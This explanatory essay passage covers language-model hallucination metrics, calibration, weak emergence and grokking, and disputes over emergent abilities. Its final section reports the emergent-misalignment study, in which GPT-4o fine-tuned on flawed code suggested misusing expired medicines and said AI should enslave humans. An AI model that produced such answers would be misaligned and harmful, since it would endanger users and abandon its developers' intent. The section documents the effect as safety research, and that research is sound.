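hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This formula excludes correct answers, so a rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer to half of the questions it did not get right, which may be a small part of the whole test. The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This matches the proposed penalty rule with *t* = 0.5, where a wrong answer loses one point.

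In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported hallucination rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra nevertheless answered more questions correctly than any other model except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

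The published rates, accuracies and net scores make it possible to work out roughly what happened to every 100 questions for four of the models:

| Model and effort setting | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Hallucination rate | Wrong as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 7% |
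| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79 | 12 | 9 | about 57% | 13% |

The last column matters most to someone who has just received an answer. By that measure, Fable 5.2 is more dependable than Opus 5.5 because it answers more questions correctly, even though its hallucination rate is higher. The two Gemini models are even more dependable, but they leave many more questions without a full answer.

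Which model is best depends on how heavily mistakes are penalized. With a penalty of one point per mistake, Fable 5.2 has the highest net score of the four models, at 67, and Argon has the lowest, at 46. With a penalty of nine points, Argon would come first with about 29, and Fable 5.2 would have about −29. That comparison is somewhat unfair to Fable 5.2, because a model told about the heavier penalty might abstain more often. This is why Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the threshold.

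These differences also complicate the explanation that hallucination persists because grading rewards guessing. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic compete on many of the same benchmarks, yet one company's model guesses on 4% of the questions it cannot answer correctly and another's guesses on more than half. Grading may encourage guessing, but developers evidently have considerable freedom to train models that abstain.

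A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, which has under two billion parameters and is tiny by current standards, has the third-lowest rate on the firm's live results page, at 8%. The effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before answering, can also matter. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11% at high effort in October, and the live page lists 4% at medium effort. Longer reasoning may lead the model to answer questions it would otherwise have declined, but two figures are not enough to establish this. Fable 5.2's net scores and accuracies imply 12 or 13 wrong answers per 100 questions at each of its three highest effort settings.

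The firm has since made a change of the kind that Kalai and colleagues asked for. In the October version of its overall ranking of models, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucination a separate weight of 5%. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right and declines the other 40 would gain 0.1 points in its overall score from one more right answer. It would lose 0.125 points from one wrong answer, because its hallucination rate would rise from zero to 2.5%. The model therefore gains from guessing only if its chance of being right is above 56%.

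### Confidence stated in words

A user often needs something between a definite answer and a refusal, such as "probably 1987, but I'm not certain". A language model can write such a sentence, or give a percentage, but it produces these words in the same way as the rest of its text. The stated confidence need not match the probabilities inside the model or how often it is right.

Models have some information about their own accuracy. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that a model's activations and its answers to questions about its accuracy both help to predict whether a statement is correct. They also reprint a comparison of GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good answers. Before this stage, the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to the options in multiple-choice questions were well calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.007. The error rose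 to 0.074 afterwards, according to OpenAI's 2023 report on the model.

Stated percentages have sometimes been much worse calibrated. For *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), Phan and colleagues collected very difficult questions from experts and asked models for an answer and a confidence between 0 and 100%. The leading models of early 2025 got fewer than 15% right, and their calibration errors were over 70 percentage points, using a slightly different formula from the one above. This probably exaggerates how overconfident they were in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that earlier leading models had failed. A model that answered most similar-looking questions correctly would still appear badly overconfident on the ones they kept.

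Training can improve stated confidence. Damani and colleagues, in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), had models give a confidence with each answer and rewarded them by a formula that includes the Brier score:

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. Stating 100% confidence gives an expected reward of 0.40, stating 50% gives 0.45, and stating 70% gives 0.49, the maximum. When the stated confidence matches the chance of being right, the expected reward is the square of that chance, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Models trained this way were as accurate as models rewarded only for correct answers and much better calibrated, including on kinds of questions that were not in the training data.

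This reward does not discourage guessing. A wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero is not penalized, so the model can always give its best guess as long as it states its confidence accurately. Whether this protects anyone depends on how people respond to the stated confidence. Precise confidence levels can also sound odd. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that is "1/365 certain" of a birthday.

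Another way to detect a guess is to ask the same question several times and compare the answers. DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays for Kalai were good evidence that it was guessing, though none of its answers expressed doubt. Software that automates this has to recognise when differently worded answers mean the same thing. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Farquhar and colleagues used a language model to group answers by meaning, then calculated the entropy across the groups. Ten answers with the same date give an entropy of zero, while ten different dates give 3.3 bits. The method detects invented details that change between attempts, but it misses a falsehood that the model has learned and repeats every time.

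## How training produces behaviour that nobody wrote

DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong birthdays for the same man, although no programmer had told it to invent anything. This behaviour came from training, as did an earlier skin classifier's reliance on surgical ink. Such behaviour is often called emergent, but the word has two very different meanings.

### Strong and weak emergence

In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) says that emergent phenomena arise from underlying processes yet are in some way independent of them. A tornado, for example, consists of air and water molecules but seems to follow a pattern of its own.

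In strong emergence, the whole has powers that the properties of its parts do not determine, and these powers act directly on the parts. A strongly emergent tornado would push molecules in ways that no law about molecules could explain. Bedau finds this "uncomfortably like magic" and doubts that science needs it. He points out that philosophers who had recently written about emergence kept citing the same few scientific papers, most of them about 25 years old.

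Weak emergence is less mysterious. A state of the whole is weakly emergent if it follows from the rules for the parts and the outside conditions, but the only way to derive it is to simulate the system by applying the rules step by step. Bedau's simplest example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. It takes place on a grid of cells, each either alive or dead, and two rules determine every step:

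- a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive
- a living cell survives if two or three of its neighbours were alive, and otherwise dies

In a row of three living cells, the two end cells have one living neighbour each, so they die. The middle cell has two and survives, and the empty cells above and below it have three, so they come alive. The row becomes a column, then a row again, and it is easy to see that this will go on forever. The R pentomino, a pattern of just five living cells, is much harder to predict. It grows irregularly, sends small patterns travelling across the grid, and settles down after 1,103 steps. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find this out is to run the pattern.

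Even a faster computer would have to run the steps, because Bedau's definition depends on whether a shorter derivation exists, not on whether people can find one. A theorem supports him in the general case. Patterns in the game can work as a computer that runs any program, and no procedure can tell for every program whether it will stop. So no procedure can tell for every starting pattern whether it will settle down. For the R pentomino, Bedau knows of no proof that a shortcut is impossible, but he thinks the empirical evidence against one is strong enough.

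Running many patterns can reveal regularities. For example, most random starting patterns soon produce a glider, a group of five cells that moves diagonally across the grid, and an observer can measure how often this happens. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, thinks the definition of weak emergence should require regularities of this kind. The added condition is that the large-scale states must be compressible, meaning that a description much shorter than a list of all the cells can capture them.

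The rules for single cells contain no reference to gliders. In *More Is Different*, the physicist Philip Anderson (1972) made the same sort of point about science in general. He accepted that all matter obeys the same basic laws, but denied that scientists could start from those laws and reconstruct the universe. Each level of organisation needs its own concepts. Physicists had every law they needed to explain superconductivity, in which a current flows without resistance, 30 years before they explained it.

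Weak emergence is enough to explain the behaviour of machine learning systems. The skin classifier's score follows from its parameters, the photograph and the arithmetic. Anyone who copies the parameters to another computer gets the same behaviour, apart from small rounding differences, so explaining it doesn't require a strongly emergent power. The parameters follow from their starting values, the data and the update rule, but people generally cannot predict from these what a network will learn without training it.

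Weak emergence is unremarkable by itself. Bedau allows that even a knife's ability to slice bread may be weakly emergent from the behaviour of its molecules. The more important questions are why the results of training are hard to foresee and whether anyone could find a shortcut to predicting them.

### Training as a complex system

In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) attribute "learning opacity" to three properties that training shares with complex natural systems. Learning opacity is the lack of understanding of how parameters change during training, which is close to what Boge called the "how". They treat training as a dynamical system, in which a fixed rule moves a state forward step by step. The state consists of all the parameters, the rule is the learning algorithm, and the training data are the environment.

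One of these properties is sensitivity to starting conditions. Biologists sometimes model a population, as a fraction of its maximum, with the formula

next value = 4 × current value × (1 − current value)

The tenth value is about 0.53 if the starting value is 0.51, but about 0.996 if it is 0.52. Nobody can measure a natural system's starting state exactly, so when a sensitive model makes a bad forecast, researchers may not know whether the error came from the model or the measurements.

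Stein and Raidl's evidence for networks is about the distribution from which developers randomly draw the starting parameters. In one experiment, a network trained successfully with one distribution but failed to train with another that differed in a single setting. In another experiment, the choice of distribution changed the test error by up to 12%. But changing the distribution alters every starting parameter at once, so it is only loosely comparable to the change from 0.51 to 0.52.

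In a more direct test, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025, *The Butterfly Effect*) made two copies of a network, changed as little as one parameter in one of them, and trained both on the same data with the same random choices. When they made the change early in training, the copies reliably ended up with different solutions, in the sense that blending their parameters gave a network with a higher loss than either copy. The networks' sensitivity to such changes fell quickly as training went on. Unlike in textbook chaos, the distance between the copies did not grow exponentially.

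Machine learning researchers know every starting parameter and the exact update rule, so they do not have the biologist's measurement problem. According to Stein and Raidl, researchers lack pragmatic understanding, the ability to anticipate roughly what a choice will do without running the calculation. They have few principled guidelines for choosing the starting distribution and often have to guess.

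The next property is feedback, which means that changing one parameter alters the slopes for others. Suppose a network has just two parameters, *a* and *b*, its output is *a* × *b*, and the correct output is 1. With the loss (*ab* − 1)², the slope for *a* is 2*b*(*ab* − 1). This slope is about −0.2 if *a* and *b* are both 0.1, but −1.8 if *b* is 1 instead, so the computer moves *a* about nine times as far. Changing *a* also alters the slope for *b*. In a real network, every update may affect the slopes for millions of other parameters.

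Stein and Raidl suggest that such feedback may be one reason researchers have no workable theory of how individual parameters change in realistic networks. Researchers therefore run experiments and generalise from the results. This can mislead them if they design experiments that favour the result they hope for, measure only performance, or rely on statistical tests whose assumptions do not hold. Some published findings have failed to replicate.

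Training is also sensitive to the data, as it must be for a network to learn different things from different examples. In an experiment from 2009, a network learned to classify shapes better or worse depending on when the researchers switched from squares, circles and equilateral triangles to more varied shapes. In another, from 2017, researchers altered one training image so slightly that people could not see the difference, and the trained network changed its answers on 16 of 30 test images. Developers therefore cannot always predict the effect of their data by looking at it. Sensitivity to data might also mean that an explanation of training on one dataset fails on another, but Stein and Raidl know of no study that has tested this.

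### A network that learned to add

*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), a paper by researchers at OpenAI and Google, reports unforeseen behaviour in a very small network. The researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to fill in tables of arithmetic and similar operations. The network received each number as an unrelated symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes between 4 and 6.

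Power and colleagues' main example was a network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. The network got almost all the training examples right in fewer than 1,000 steps, but did little better than chance on the rest of the table until about step 100,000. Its accuracy on the rest then rose, and was close to perfect after nearly a million steps. They called this late generalisation "grokking". A developer who stopped at step 50,000 would have concluded that the network could only memorise.

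In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what a similar network had learned. Their network added numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. For example, 100 + 50 = 150, which is 37 more than a full turn, so the answer is 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

The network learned to treat numbers as rotations. It represents a number *a* by the cosine and sine of an angle, *wa*, where *w* is 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number called the frequency. It then combines the two inputs using a rule from school trigonometry:

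cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

A similar rule gives the sine. For each possible answer *c*, the network then calculates cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.

One frequency would not separate the answers well. At frequency 14, each step of 1 turns the dial by 14 of its 113 marks. The wrong answer 45 is 8 steps from the correct answer, 37, so the dial turns by 112 marks, almost a full circle, and 45 would score 0.998, compared with 1 for 37. The network mainly used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 35, the answer 45 scores −0.99. If all five had equal weight, 37 would score 5 in total and 45 about 1.4.

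Nanda and colleagues had good evidence that the network worked this way. A weighted sum of these cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in its output scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output increased the loss a lot. Removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output was slightly harmful noise.

### Beneath the sudden jump

The researchers could now go back and look for this method at earlier stages of training. They calculated the loss using only the five frequencies, and also the loss on the training pairs with those frequencies removed. Training turned out to have three phases (an epoch is one pass through the training data):

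| Epochs | Loss on training pairs | Loss on new pairs | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Falls | Stays high | It memorises the training pairs without using the five frequencies |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Stays low | Stays high | The trigonometric method gradually forms |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Stays low | Drops suddenly | The memorised solution disappears |

In the middle phase, removing the five frequencies hurt the network's performance more and more, even on pairs it had already memorised. The network was gradually switching methods, although its results with the frequencies intact hardly changed on either old or new pairs.

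The researchers attribute the switch to weight decay, a common training technique that keeps pulling all parameters towards zero. The trigonometric method needs smaller parameters than memorising does, so weight decay pushes the network towards it once both fit the training data. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, their networks did not grok this task. But Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their main division example, so grokking does not always require it.

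These results suggest that a sudden new ability need not come from a sudden change inside the network. Tracking the right quantity would have revealed progress thousands of epochs before the jump. But Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies to track only because they had already analysed the finished network, which took a lot of manual work. They also say they have no general way to predict when such a jump will happen. It is not always clear whether one will happen at all. For the operation *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, Power and colleagues saw no generalisation within their training budget, even when they trained on 95% of the table.

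Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, an essay defending American mathematics funding, adds that the researchers could decode the network only because they recognised the mathematics in it. The wave patterns belong to Fourier analysis, which is about two centuries old. As with superconductivity, the researchers needed the right concept as well as all the numbers.

### Predicting what a network will learn

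Researchers have since gained some control over grokking. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it on tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic-like tasks. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression, so it is not limited to neural networks.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) also found the trigonometric method in an image-generating network that learned to add numbers shown as pictures. But the task alone does not determine the method. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) cites evidence that networks that lack attention can learn to add without these trigonometric rules.

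*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct challenge to the claim that training is unpredictable. It studies a two-layer network with 512 neurons that adds modulo 23. Each neuron has 23 input parameters and 23 output parameters, and any list of 23 numbers is the sum of a constant and 11 waves of different frequencies. All 11 frequencies are present in random amounts at the start of training, and each neuron has essentially one left by the end.

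He and colleagues studied a simplified version of the network with very small starting parameters and proved that the frequencies in a neuron compete. All of them grow, but one grows fastest if it starts out large and its input and output waves are already close to the right alignment. Its lead increases until it dominates the neuron. Which frequency dominates therefore depends on the random starting values, and someone who knows those values can predict which it will probably be without training the network.

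Nanda and colleagues had earlier found that the important frequencies were unused while their network memorised. In the network of He and colleagues, trained on 75% of the pairs with stronger weight decay, all the frequencies were already growing during memorisation, and weight decay later removed the weaker ones. This difference matters to anyone hoping for advance warning of grokking.

He and colleagues analysed their network in terms of waves from the start, because earlier researchers had found wave patterns in networks that add. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) tries to explain why training produces such patterns, using the statistics of the training data. The paper suggests that this approach could predict what structure a network will form before anyone trains it, and extends it to another simple task, the logical operation "exclusive or".

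### Is some of the opacity irreducible?

Stein and Raidl conclude that some opacity may be irreducible, because sensitivity and feedback are fundamental to how networks learn and can't be removed without changing learning itself. They suspect that looking for ways to reduce opacity, other than building interpretable systems from the start, "might be a pipe dream".

The premise is plausible, but it doesn't follow that such systems are beyond understanding. The addition networks have random starting values, feedback between parameters and sensitivity to data, and researchers still discovered how they work. The explanation also held across different amounts of training data, although the delay before generalisation disappeared when there was enough data.

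Perhaps only the fine detail is irreducible. We may never be able to predict the final value of each parameter in a large network without training it. But biologists can describe how populations of predators and prey rise and fall without following each hunt, and Stein and Raidl themselves recommend looking for a similarly coarse description of networks. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) is more optimistic. It argues that a mathematical "learning mechanics" is already emerging, partly from simplified cases that researchers can solve exactly and partly from theories of how settings such as the step size affect training.

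This optimism also goes beyond the evidence from addition. Addition has an exact mathematical solution that people already knew, and the networks are tiny. No such solution exists for recognising melanomas or holding a conversation, so a short description of what the network learned may not exist either. As with the R pentomino, though, failing to find a shortcut does not prove that none exists.

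Even if training stays unpredictable, people can study the finished network. Nanda and colleagues decoded theirs before they understood how training had produced it.

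## Abilities and traits that appear unexpectedly

Researchers could decode the addition network because it was tiny, but developers of a large language model mostly have to test it to find out what it can do. To save time and money, they often test something smaller or narrower than the full system, such as a smaller model before they train the large one, a single skill of a general assistant, or one agent before they set fifty to work together. These tests are informative only if the full system behaves much like what was tested, and researchers have found cases of all three kinds in which it behaved differently.

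### Abilities that smaller models lacked

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Extending the trend from the smaller models would therefore not have predicted the ability. The paper collected results, most already published, for model families such as OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA and PaLM. In most of the tests, the prompt contained a few solved examples followed by a new problem.

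On a set of arithmetic problems, such as adding three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, when scores rose sharply. LaMDA models showed a similar jump at 68 billion. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

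Even a large model's failure at a task did not always mean that a larger one would fail. In one test, a model has to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance even with 175 billion parameters, and its developers suspected that its design or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later did better than chance without the changes they had suggested.

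All of these models are now obsolete, but researchers still disagree about what the results showed.

### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, objected that the sharp jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has ten symbols and counts as right only if all ten are right. If a model gets each symbol right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰:

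| Accuracy per symbol | Whole answer right | Average number of wrong symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

The first model would usually score zero on a test of 100 questions. Someone who looked only at whole answers would conclude that it could not do the task at all, although it gets half the symbols right.

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that accuracy at three-digit addition was 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% for one with 13 billion and 80% for one with 175 billion. By the same arithmetic, these scores would correspond to about 32%, 53% and 95% per digit if every answer had four digits and each had to be right independently. Model size roughly doubles in the first step but grows 13-fold in the second, so the gains need to be compared per doubling. Whole-answer accuracy rose by about 6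 points per doubling in the first step and about 19 in the second, which looks like a take-off. Per-digit accuracy rose by about 19 points per doubling and then by about 11, so it shows no take-off.

Schaeffer and his colleagues tested this idea on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted the wrong tokens in each answer instead of marking it right or wrong, the same outputs showed smooth improvement. When they kept the all-or-nothing marking but added many more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance.

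They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Two all-or-nothing measures accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities that other researchers had identified there. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model ranks the correct option first. This is weaker evidence than the rescoring, because both measures are standard for marking language tasks. Finally, they made image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing strict measures.

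Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. They warned that marking without partial credit can hide gradual progress, and on six BIG-Bench tasks they found that the loss was already improving in models whose scores were still near chance. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, because scores also jumped on tasks where the model only has to choose an option. They also could not tell from the smoothly improving loss at what model size the scores would start to rise.

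An all-or-nothing measure can also be the right one because, as Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) point out in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, the measure people care about in practice may be discontinuous. A ten-digit phone number with nine correct digits reaches the wrong person. For someone who needs the whole number, a model's ability to supply it appears suddenly, even if a researcher tracking single digits could have predicted it.

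### Jumps that remain under other measures

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. Pretraining loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 datasets. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size.

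On eight of the datasets, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which contained exam questions or mathematical word problems, models did no better than guessing until the loss fell below about 2.2, which is like giving the correct token a probability of 11%.

Du and colleagues checked the examination questions with continuous measures. The probability of the correct option also began to rise sharply only below the threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but it can improve without the model getting better at identifying the correct option. With four options and squared errors summed over all of them, a model that puts all its probability on a random option averages 1.5, while one that gives each option 25% scores 0.75 (lower is better). This matters for the earlier dispute because Schaeffer and his co-authors had used the Brier score to show that LaMDA's jumps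 disappeared.

Another explanation is that whether a model learns a skill depends partly on chance. Most studies train only one model of each size. If the chance of learning a skill is 20%, 50% and 80% at three increasing sizes, one run at each size could easily produce two failures and then a success. The skill would seem to appear at a threshold, even though the chance of learning it had risen steadily.

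Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found this pattern by training small networks from hundreds of random starting points. The networks learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many network sizes, the runs fell into two groups, those that could add the longer numbers and those that could not. The share of successful runs grew gradually with size, even where the most common result jumped from failure to success. The two groups remained under a continuous measure, the loss on each answer's worst token. However, successful runs first appeared abruptly at a definite minimum size, well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

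Training large models hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took two existing language models, randomised their last layers and resumed training, 80 times for each setting. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the training data, runs of the model with half a billion parameters split into two groups, while runs of a model three times as large all scored around or above the level of guessing. The lower-scoring group scored near zero, well below guessing, because those runs did not answer in the multiple-choice format. The ability that appeared suddenly was therefore largely the ability to answer in the required format, not knowledge of law or history.

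Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked inside models for the cause of unexpected abilities. They studied copies of small language models saved during training. The models came in five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten random starting points for each size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All the models in the two largest sizes learned it, but some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average.

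In each run, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose sharply between two saved copies of the model, usually 1,000 training steps apart out of 143,000. At the same time, parts of the model's attention, which moves information between tokens (words or parts of words), changed from spreading about equally over all earlier tokens to concentrating on the useful ones. The researchers then replaced the patterns of 16 attention components in the copy from just before the jump with those from just after it. This recovered most of the new ability. The jump therefore reflected a real change in a specific part of the mechanism, though these models and tasks are much simpler than anything in commercial use.

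*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends this kind of check. A claim of emergence is stronger if it holds for different measures, prompts and mixtures of easy and hard questions, and if researchers can connect it to a mechanism. Few of the abilities on the 2022 list have passed all these checks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that the choice of measure explains some but not all reported jumps, and that researchers often do not know which jumps reflect a change in mechanism.

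### Forecasting an ability

If developers could predict abilities from small models, it would matter less whether performance rises sharply as models grow. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's score on a set of programming problems from models trained with up to 1,000 times less computing power. According to *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023), OpenAI did not disclose its method and acknowledged that it still could not predict some abilities.

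Pretraining loss is much easier to predict than test scores. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, explained part of the difference using five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For example, a model might give the correct option a probability of 0.01 and its closest rival 0.005, while a larger model gives them 0.03 and 0.04. The larger model triples the probability of the correct option but picks the wrong one. To predict the score, a developer must therefore also predict how the probability of each wrong option changes with scale.

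For about 90% of the questions in one science set, the log-probability of the correct option was strongly correlated with computing power. When the researchers compared the correct option with the incorrect ones, the correlation was strong for only 40% of the questions. Switching to the Brier score, which is continuous, did not restore the lost predictability, so a continuous measure does not always make progress easy to forecast.

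Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the rest, scores were noisy, showed no trend, got worse, changed direction or jumped. Trends also depended on details of the test, since scores on a set of common-sense questions rose predictably in one study but not in another that offered fewer answer options. Developers therefore have to check that a clear trend in one setting holds in the next.

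Snell and colleagues tried to predict abilities that small models do not yet show. They gave weak models extra training on a task, known as fine-tuning, and found that the ability then appeared at a higher loss, that is, in less capable models. The more task data they used, the earlier it appeared:

loss at which the ability appears = *k* × (log *D*)^α + *C*

Here *D* is the amount of task data, and the researchers fit *k*, α and *C* to the results. They then extended the curve down to the few examples that fit in a prompt. On four benchmarks their predictions fell within 0.1 of the true loss, and in some cases they needed only models trained with a quarter of the necessary computing power. For comparison, the largest version of GPT-3 took about 13 times the computing power of the 13-billion-parameter version.

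Changes inside a model can also signal that an ability is about to appear. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small language models with identical settings and recorded when each formed an attention component that looks at the preceding token. The timing almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models learned to continue repeated patterns, typically 975 steps ahead, or about 15% of training. But in an artificial language, the same sign gave a false alarm in all ten runs where Howe had blocked the ability, while a stricter rule that combined several conditions gave no false alarms.

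These methods all require someone to name the ability first. Snell and colleagues need training data for the task, and Howe needs to know which component comes before the ability, so neither method can identify abilities that nobody has thought to test. Park notes that no systematic mathematical theory yet predicts which forms of reasoning will appear at a given scale.

### Why a jump is not enough

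Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, think that both sides of the dispute over measures have the wrong idea of emergence. Like Berenstain, they say emergence requires a much shorter description of the whole that still predicts what the system will do. Engineers, for example, can describe water by its pressure and flow without following its molecules. They could do this even if the molecules had come together gradually, so emergence doesn't require a jump.

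A sudden jump in performance also does not establish emergence, because a network whose accuracy on addition rises from 8% to 80% may have learned either a general procedure or a large collection of special cases. Krakauer and his co-authors want evidence from inside the network that it uses compressed representations. By this standard, the case for emergence is stronger for the small addition network than for GPT-3, because five frequencies describe most of what the small network's parameters do.

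Krakauer and his co-authors also point out that language models differ from the standard examples in physics. Water molecules are all alike and follow simple rules, so any complicated pattern comes from their interaction. Training adjusts each parameter of a language model separately to fit an enormous body of human writing, and much of the structure in the model's behaviour may come from that writing. They think "learning" often describes this well enough.

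Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, defends the word "emergent". He argues that networks are sensitive, nonlinear systems whose abilities belong to the whole and cannot be derived from what single neurons do, and that people debating the measures miss this. He may be right that the abilities belong to the whole network, but he applies the argument even to a network that recognises cats. By that standard, nearly everything a trained network does is emergent, including what its developers intended, so the argument doesn't help them tell which abilities will surprise them.

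Rapid progress from one generation of models to the next is not evidence of an emergent ability in the sense of Wei and colleagues. Their definition compares smaller and larger models, whereas successive commercial models may also differ in their data, their training methods and how long they reason. One example of such progress is on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. At launch, people could solve every environment, while the leading models scored under 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79% on the standard set-up, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

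A model's score also depends on how the test is set up. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard version and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, as Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Its parameters were presumably the same in both runs. To show that the ability depends on scale, researchers would have to train models of several sizes in the same way and give them the same test.

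### A narrow flaw with broad effects

Extra training on one task can change a model's behaviour on others. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment, first reported in February 2025, in which researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests. Every answer in the training data was code with an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

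The fine-tuned model also gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code. When a user said they were bored, it suggested looking for expired medicines that could make them feel woozy. When asked for philosophical thoughts, it said that AI should enslave humans. The researchers asked eight open-ended questions like these and had another copy of GPT-4o judge the answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, meaning harmful ones that its developers would not want, 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

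They ran three controls to find out which part of the training mattered:

| Extra training | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions | Explanation this counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, with no mention of the flaw | 20% | |
| Secure code | No similar effect | Any extra training on code causes it |
| Complying with harmful requests | No similar effect | The model has simply stopped refusing |
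| The same insecure code, but the user asks for it, for instance for teaching | No similar effect | Insecure code is enough by itself |

The last control is the most revealing because only the request differed. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model responds to the apparent intent behind the training answers, since it is helpful to supply insecure code for a class but not to slip it into a customer's program. The second control also distinguishes the effect from an ordinary loss of safeguards, because models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests.

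The effect was stronger in more capable models, reaching about 50% in GPT-4.1, and was nearly absent in weaker ones. It also occurred with other training data, including bad medical advice, risky financial advice and even lists of numbers. To make the lists, the researchers told a model to be evil and had it continue number sequences, then removed the instruction from the data. Models trained on these lists gave more misaligned answers when the format of a question resembled the training data. Similarly, some models trained on insecure code appeared normal until the researchers asked for answers as Python code.

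Stopping training early did not look like a promising way to prevent misalignment, because there was no clear point at which the model had learned the coding task but not the misalignment. The researchers tested an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, every ten steps during fine-tuning. Copies trained on secure and insecure code began to diverge in their misalignment after about 40 steps, while they were still getting better at the coding task.

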